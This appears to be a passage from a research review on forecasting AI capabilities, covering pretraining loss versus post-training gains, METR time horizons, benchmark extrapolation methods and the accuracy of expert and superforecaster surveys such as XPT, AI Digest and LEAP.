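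In published experiments on how task scores change with pretraining loss, the relationship is predictable in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can alter it completely. Like the scaling laws for the loss itself, this relationship is best treated as a local fit that holds while the setup stays the same.

### What post-training adds

All of these experiments study models after pretraining but before post-training. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published a comparison that includes the effects of post-training, as part of an argument against using loss alone to set shared limits on AI development. The figures below appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

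| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(Losses are comparable only within a company.)

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by more than ten points. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss falls by 0.002 and the score rises by 22 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. A forecaster who knew only the losses would have expected GPT-4o and o3 to be about equally capable.

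GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with ranking models by loss. It has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. That gap is much too large to be noise in the index, and it doesn't depend much on how Anthropic calculates the score, since o1 scores about 143 and o3 about 147 on Epoch AI's own index.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which takes place after developers measure the pretraining loss. A pretrained model might solve a certain problem in one attempt out of a hundred. After enough reinforcement learning, it might solve the problem in most attempts, but its recorded pretraining loss would not change.

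Much of what models learn this way is how to use a long written chain of reasoning to break a problem into parts, check their work and try again when something looks wrong. The ten-step example illustrates how much this can help. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 gets all ten right 11% of the time. If it learns to notice every mistake and retry the step once, its chance per step rises to $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$ and it gets all ten right 66% of the time. With two retries, that rises to 92%. Real models miss some of their mistakes and repeat others, so the actual gain would be smaller. But such an improvement needs no change in how well the model predicts ordinary text.

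Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that a given loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. The OpenAI figures fit this view. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that a lower loss raises the level a model reaches with ordinary post-training. How far a model exceeds that level depends on what the developer does next. Even the minimum assumes competent post-training, because it is hard to get useful work out of a pretrained model that nobody has turned into an assistant.

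Kaplan picked these examples to make a point, and in some of his other figures the loss tracks ability more closely. The article by 机器之心 gives the losses and scores of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. The losses range from 0.250 down to 0.225 and the scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. Their correlation is about −0.95, but almost any two series that both improve over time would correlate. Still, only one pair of models is clearly out of order. Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than an internal model from August but scores 1.6 points more, a difference small enough to be measurement error.

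The results probably differ because Anthropic's post-training changed less over those six months than OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3. A forecaster can learn quite a lot about general ability from the loss when post-training methods are similar, but a change in methods shifts the relationship between loss and ability by an amount the forecaster can't tell from old data.

Pachocki puts more emphasis on pretraining. According to 机器之心, he argues that a fall in the loss can give warning of emergent abilities that nobody has measured yet. The results on loss thresholds lend this some support. But from such a warning the developer would learn only that something new might appear, not whether to test for better poetry or better cyberattacks.

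Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool and thinks it reflects a model's abilities much better than the total computing power used in training. Better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, well below what many outsiders had assumed. So a forecaster who can see a model's loss can judge its abilities better than one who can only estimate the size of its training run.

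### METR's hypothesis about the missing acceleration

Post-training may also help explain an unresolved puzzle in OpenAI's loss data. Cotra and Denain found that the company's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026. If loss and ability are related at all, capabilities indices should have sped up too, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's, the MCI, has a break in its trend at that time.

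On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a short research note. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in the quality of their pretraining and in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both types of progress. METR adds that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

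An invented example shows how this could hide the acceleration. Suppose that an index rose by 14 points in 2025, with 2 points coming from better pretraining and 12 from better use of tokens. If pretraining then contributed 10 points in 2026 and better use of tokens contributed 4, the index would rise by 14 points again, with no sign of the sharp bend in the loss.

The weakness of this explanation is that progress in using tokens would have to slow down at about the time pretraining speeds up, and by about the right amount. This could happen if a developer moved researchers and computing power from one kind of work to the other, as OpenAI may have done when it cleared its pretraining backlog. The backlog also suggests a simpler explanation. The top score on an index belongs to whichever company is ahead, so a company catching up in pretraining might not change the overall trend.

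METR presents its idea as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports, but the idea can be tested. If it is right, scores should follow the loss more closely when models must answer without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI's scores in that setting should have accelerated in 2026. There is already a hint of this in 机器之心's report that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell.

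### Forecasts from inside the network

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe instead used an earlier, simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, to predict when a model would form induction heads and gain the ability to copy.

Howe trained 30 very small, two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in their random starting point. The ability appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as they formed the precursor, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training before the ability appeared.

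Howe also tested the loss as a warning signal. Even with the best threshold, which he chose with hindsight, it gave a median warning of only 50 steps. The loss ranked the models as well as the precursor did (both correlations were 0.977), but this was because it was already falling as the ability arrived. The models' early, partial success at copying did not help predict the timing (the correlation was −0.03).

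He then used the precursor to forecast when the ability would appear. He set a window 300 steps wide using half of the 30 models, and the ability appeared inside it in all 15 of the others. He applied the same rule to new models without adjusting it, and it was right for all 10 wider models and for 9 out of 10 models trained on a different language.

The results are impressive for a field where people rarely test their warning signs this strictly. But the forecast had an easy baseline to beat, because models with identical settings develop in similar ways. Someone who had seen a few earlier runs could have guessed step 6,500 every time and been off by at most about 14%. The precursor reduced the error to about 2%.

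The fixed delay of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the delay grew by a factor of 2.27. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, so he replaced the fixed delay with that proportion. The new rule passed a test on five more models with a learning rate he had not used before, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

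Larger public models provide only partial confirmation. Howe examined training snapshots from three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and found that the precursor came before the ability in all three. In OLMo-2, it was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet do the copying task. But developers usually publish only one training run for each configuration, so Howe could not use these snapshots to test whether the method would predict differences between individual runs. Five sets of Pythia models gained the ability at about the same point, after 2.1 billion tokens.

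It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the abilities people worry about. Howe knew which mechanism to look for, whereas skill at hacking or chemistry probably draws on many mechanisms. Much of that skill may also come from post-training, which his experiments did not include. The method also works only once a training run is under way. If the same proportions held for a run of 100 days, it would give about 16 days' notice of an ability that appeared on the last day. That might be enough time to prepare a test for the ability, but by then the developer would have paid for most of the run.

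## How well can test scores and task lengths be extrapolated?

Fairly simple curves can predict the best score on an established benchmark a few months ahead to within about ten percentage points. Researchers have tested longer forecasts much less, and a change in training methods can make them badly wrong. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but a forecast based on it depends heavily on which part of the trend the forecaster extends.

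Most of these methods need only published scores and release dates, so outsiders can use them too.

### From a date or a compute budget to a score

The simplest method is to plot the best score so far against release date or training compute and extend the curve. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters use an S-shaped curve:

$$y = \sigma(ax+b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

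Here $y$ is the score as a fraction, $x$ is the date or the logarithm of compute, and the forecaster fits $a$ and $b$ to past models' scores. On this curve the odds of success, $y/(1-y)$, grow by the same factor each year. If the best score rises from 30% to 50% in one year, the odds go from 3:7 to 1:1. The curve then gives 70% the next year and 84% the year after.

A benchmark may have only a handful of record-setting models, so a direct fit can be unreliable. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, $z$, and then convert it into a score:

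$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez+f)$$

The measure of general ability can combine results from many tests. It can also be an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Forecasters fit the straight line only to record-setting models, because those are the ones they want to predict. They fit the S-curve to all models, because they assume that models with the same general ability get the same score.

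Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed an influential version of this called observational scaling laws. They used published models instead of training their own. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Ruan's team made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted mix of scores that best separates the models. This common factor accounted for around 80% of the variation in scores, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at science questions too. Within a family of similar models, a forecaster can predict the factor from compute and then predict a benchmark score from the factor.

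This method takes little compute, but it doesn't work for a new family of models until someone has tested a few models in that family. A fit to older families also leaves out later improvements in algorithms, so it would underestimate future models.

### Backtests of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues tried six combinations of input and intermediate measure on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally used the first three to predict the fourth. These are the typical errors for record-setting models (0.1 means ten percentage points):

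| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Common factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this works because algorithms had improved and compute had grown fairly steadily over time. But the date only helps predict the scores of the leading models. It was the worst of four measures for predicting the scores of all the models, with an error of 0.146, presumably because developers keep releasing weak models as well as strong ones.

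I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 0.082 and 0.095.

Few models set records, and some test windows were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The group then used release date and Chatbot Arena rating to forecast AI agents' scores in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple set of tools and 87% for agents with the best available setup. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively.

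The large gap on SWE-Bench Verified comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the group's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. That 29-point difference is about three times the method's typical error in the backtest. The group expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best setups, but not until January 2028 with the simple one. A benchmark forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who will run the test and with what tools.

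The forecasters were least certain about RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. They expected agents to match human experts on it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer planning a training run may care more about how well a model of that size could score after good post-training than about how well the average one scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. They fitted an S-curve to the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At $10^{24}$ operations, they estimated this score at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level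 science questions.

They checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period, usually three months, and testing them on models from the next. The share of new models under the curve differed from the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. These errors measure how many models score above the curve, not how far above it they score. If 2% of models should score above it and 4.2% do, the error is 2.2 points however high those models score.

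The test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. It is good evidence that a limit for models of a familiar size holds for a few months, but no evidence about models larger than any in the data. In a further check on models released up to March 2026, the old limits mostly held.

Mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Someone who had used the early mathematics results to choose a model size would have chosen one far larger than necessary.

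Zhang and colleagues also extracted common factors from the benchmark scores. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. This supports forecasting with a single general factor, but suggests that compute does not reliably predict whatever the other two factors measure.

### Small experiments

A developer can also train small models and extrapolate their results on the task itself. In 2023, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

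Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked how small the models used to fit scaling laws can be. They fitted laws for the loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The main obstacle was tuning, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the group tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Running that many combinations is practical because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

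Even well-tuned small models don't support very long extrapolations. The group repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

This uncertainty can change a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalization layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal signals at a steady scale. One design did better at every size where the fit was reliable. The extrapolated curves showed the other design overtaking it at larger sizes if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. The curves therefore could not have settled the question, and the researchers sensibly chose the first design partly because it was also easier to tune.

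These experiments also predict only the loss, which is a good guide to ability only while the training data stays the same.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information out of each model by giving it a worked solution to a hard problem and recording how well it predicted each token. A model that cannot solve the problem alone may still predict the right next step. The researchers calculated 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions, with extra weight on rare or uncertain tokens.

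Combinations of these statistics predicted how 18 models would rank on benchmarks that the group had held out, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, since each test included the models that the group had used to choose the combination. Ranking existing models is also easier than predicting a future model's score.

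They extrapolated from early points in a training run to points with 18 times as much compute, and roughly halved the error of existing methods. They also used tiny models to rank 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion parameters, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing would take. That could help with the case Lourie and colleagues leave open, where the data changes. However, both uses require worked solutions, so someone has to know which task to ask about and how to do it.

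### How a capabilities index works

Any single benchmark eventually becomes useless for forecasting because the best models get nearly everything right. A capabilities index such as Epoch AI's gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The usual approach comes from item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big)$$

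Here $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values of $\theta_m$, $d_b$ and $\alpha_b$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so the index's makers choose them.

Suppose that three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4, and that $\alpha_b$ is 1 for both benchmarks:

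| Ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, the first improvement raises the score by 38 points and the second by only 10. On the hard benchmark, the gains are reversed. The index rises by 2 each time. Models also don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

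Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability only if the assumed curve is right, and the choice of benchmarks determines which abilities the index measures. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both areas, where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

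A high score on Epoch's index also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon has a more natural unit than an index. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, divides the calculation into three steps. Researchers first record how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finally they find the task length at which that chance is 50%. In a formula,

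$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with length. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, the model succeeds about 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour tasks. A user who needs 80% reliability would say that this model has a horizon of two hours.

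The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and 2025, which should have made them grow unusually fast. Growth didn't slow afterwards, so the underlying ability may have been improving faster than before.

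The human completion times are another source of error. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

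The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. It would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks, which could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check for this without more data.

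### What the doubling time implies

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $m$ months it is

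$$h = h_0 \times 2^{m/T}$$

| Starting point and period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, after one year | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 hour, after two years | 11 hours | 102 hours |
| 27 hours, after one year | 89 hours | 272 hours |

A full-time working month is about 167 hours. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, models would reach that length in nine or ten months at the faster rate and in about 18 months at the slower one. An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time, whose effect grows the further ahead someone forecasts. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, models on the faster trend would reach a month-long horizon only about four months later.

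Cotra's own forecast illustrates how hard the trend is to use. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because growth might have sped up (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

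METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to her original guess. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early February, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by early November. Either the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, which is quite possible given its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones. Her guess may have been about right, but we can't be sure because the tasks changed.

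### The tasks behind the trend

METR had already changed its tasks in January 2026, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth per year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

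Long tasks are the most important ones for measuring current models, and METR has the least data on them. METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

Elicitation affects these results too, though less than it affected the SWE-Bench forecasts. When METR switched to different testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the differences between the two sets of software could have been due to chance, and on the new tasks both gave very similar results for the three models METR compared.

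A less visible problem is selection bias in which benchmarks get extrapolated. Researchers tend to design tests that current models can partly do, and forecasters tend to extrapolate the ones where scores are moving. Developers then train for the same kinds of task. Tests on which models have made no progress rarely become well known, so the popular trends, taken together, probably make AI progress look faster and more general than it is.

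METR's November update partly corrected this by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a long enough record of performance on them to extrapolate.

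Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the trend and real work is enormous. He compared horizons from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI with horizons estimated by converting models' scores on Epoch's index into METR's units. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

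Some of that gap may come from the conversion, which adds its own error to METR's, and employees' tasks differ from METR's in ways other than messiness. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, even an accurate forecast of METR's chart would poorly predict how much work companies can hand over to AI.

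## How accurate have forecasters been?

Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and their forecasts have been least accurate when made several years ahead. A self-selected group that forecast benchmark scores for 2025 did much better, though it predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies reached. These records are all short, and many of the errors probably have the same cause.

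### How to score a forecast

The organisers of a good survey or tournament write down in advance how they will decide the result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to predict the highest score any model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Only the first three tiers of FrontierMath count for this question, and they range from hard undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist.

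Some questions also need a fallback. LEAP's question on how many US working hours involve generative AI relies on a future edition of a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If no new edition appears, the organisers will use a similar study, and failing that, the panel's own estimate.

When forecasters give probabilities, researchers usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

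$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the score on that question is $(0.023-1)^2 \approx 0.95$. If they hadn't, the score would have been about 0.0005.

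Under this rule, forecasters can't expect to gain from exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$ can expect a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$. But a bad score on one question proves little, because if a well-calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to many unrelated events, about one in 43 of them should happen.

Forecasters can give intervals for quantities such as benchmark scores. About 80% of the results should fall inside their 80% intervals. If far fewer do, the forecasters were overconfident, and if far more do, their intervals were wider than necessary.

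Scenarios are harder to score because they describe a sequence of dated events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use a "pace of progress" multiplier to check AI 2027, a detailed scenario they published with colleagues in April 2025. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, leading AI companies in the scenario reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

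### Two questions that went wrong

Even a carefully written question can become impossible to score if the company it concerns controls the measure and drops it. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included four questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. One was whether the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the organisers had to void the question.

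LEAP's first report contained a subtler mistake. Murphy and colleagues wrote three long scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. They asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the report presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

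A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why these are different quantities. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average:

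$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Either way, she would not report the 23% she believes.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation during a long survey, and one superforecaster later admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected the wording of its report, but its researchers defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so scoring the answers requires an agreed procedure. They added that the report's main findings did not depend on the question, which titotal accepts. That seems fair, but the 23% is close to unusable because nobody can tell which question each panelist was answering.

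### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer developments in AI, energy and weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on specific tests, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

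| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

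Experts may have forecast AI better than superforecasters because people tend to expect a lot from their own field and AI advanced quickly, not necessarily because they understood AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

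Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. For AI, this supports curve-fitting over unaided judgement, at least when there is a trend to extend.

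The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on long-term risks to trust, but the most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years.

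The group forecast values for the end of 2025, and the survey's aggregate is the median of everyone's central forecasts. Epoch AI published these results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
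| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.)

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. Someone who assumed no change would have been off by about 30 points. The group was about as accurate as statistical methods. On SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the best available setups were wrong in the same directions as the survey's, but by slightly less.

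Some of these results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so a stronger model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so the starting and final scores are hard to compare. After Epoch AI published its analysis, the OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which turned a close forecast into a moderate underestimate.

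The forecasts about risk were mixed. The group gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. Both happened. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the group had given only a 30% chance. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, almost the same as the score for answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

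The group's largest error was on revenue. Part of it came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue only to double or triple in the year, and even triple the correct figure, $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

Some participants also gave 80% intervals. For the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, 58% did. The benchmark figure pools almost 700 intervals but only five results, so if AI had progressed a little faster on one benchmark, dozens of intervals would have missed together.

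The individual rankings are hard to interpret because people answered at different times. Those who answered later had seen o3's results and so had less to predict. Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. That was sensible, but he also co-wrote AI 2027, so he was still judging a survey in which his co-authors were competing.

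Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Accuracy on the 2025 benchmarks is therefore little help in judging which group is right about 2030.

### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP is the most ambitious of these projects. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at AI companies. They are less self-selected than AI Digest's forecasters were, and they spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

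On FrontierMath, where panelists saw a starting score of 19%, the median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures, and the public expected only 50% by 2030. The actual score for the end of 2025 was 40.7%, about 10 points above the experts' median forecast. It still fell just inside the range they thought likely, because the median expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%.

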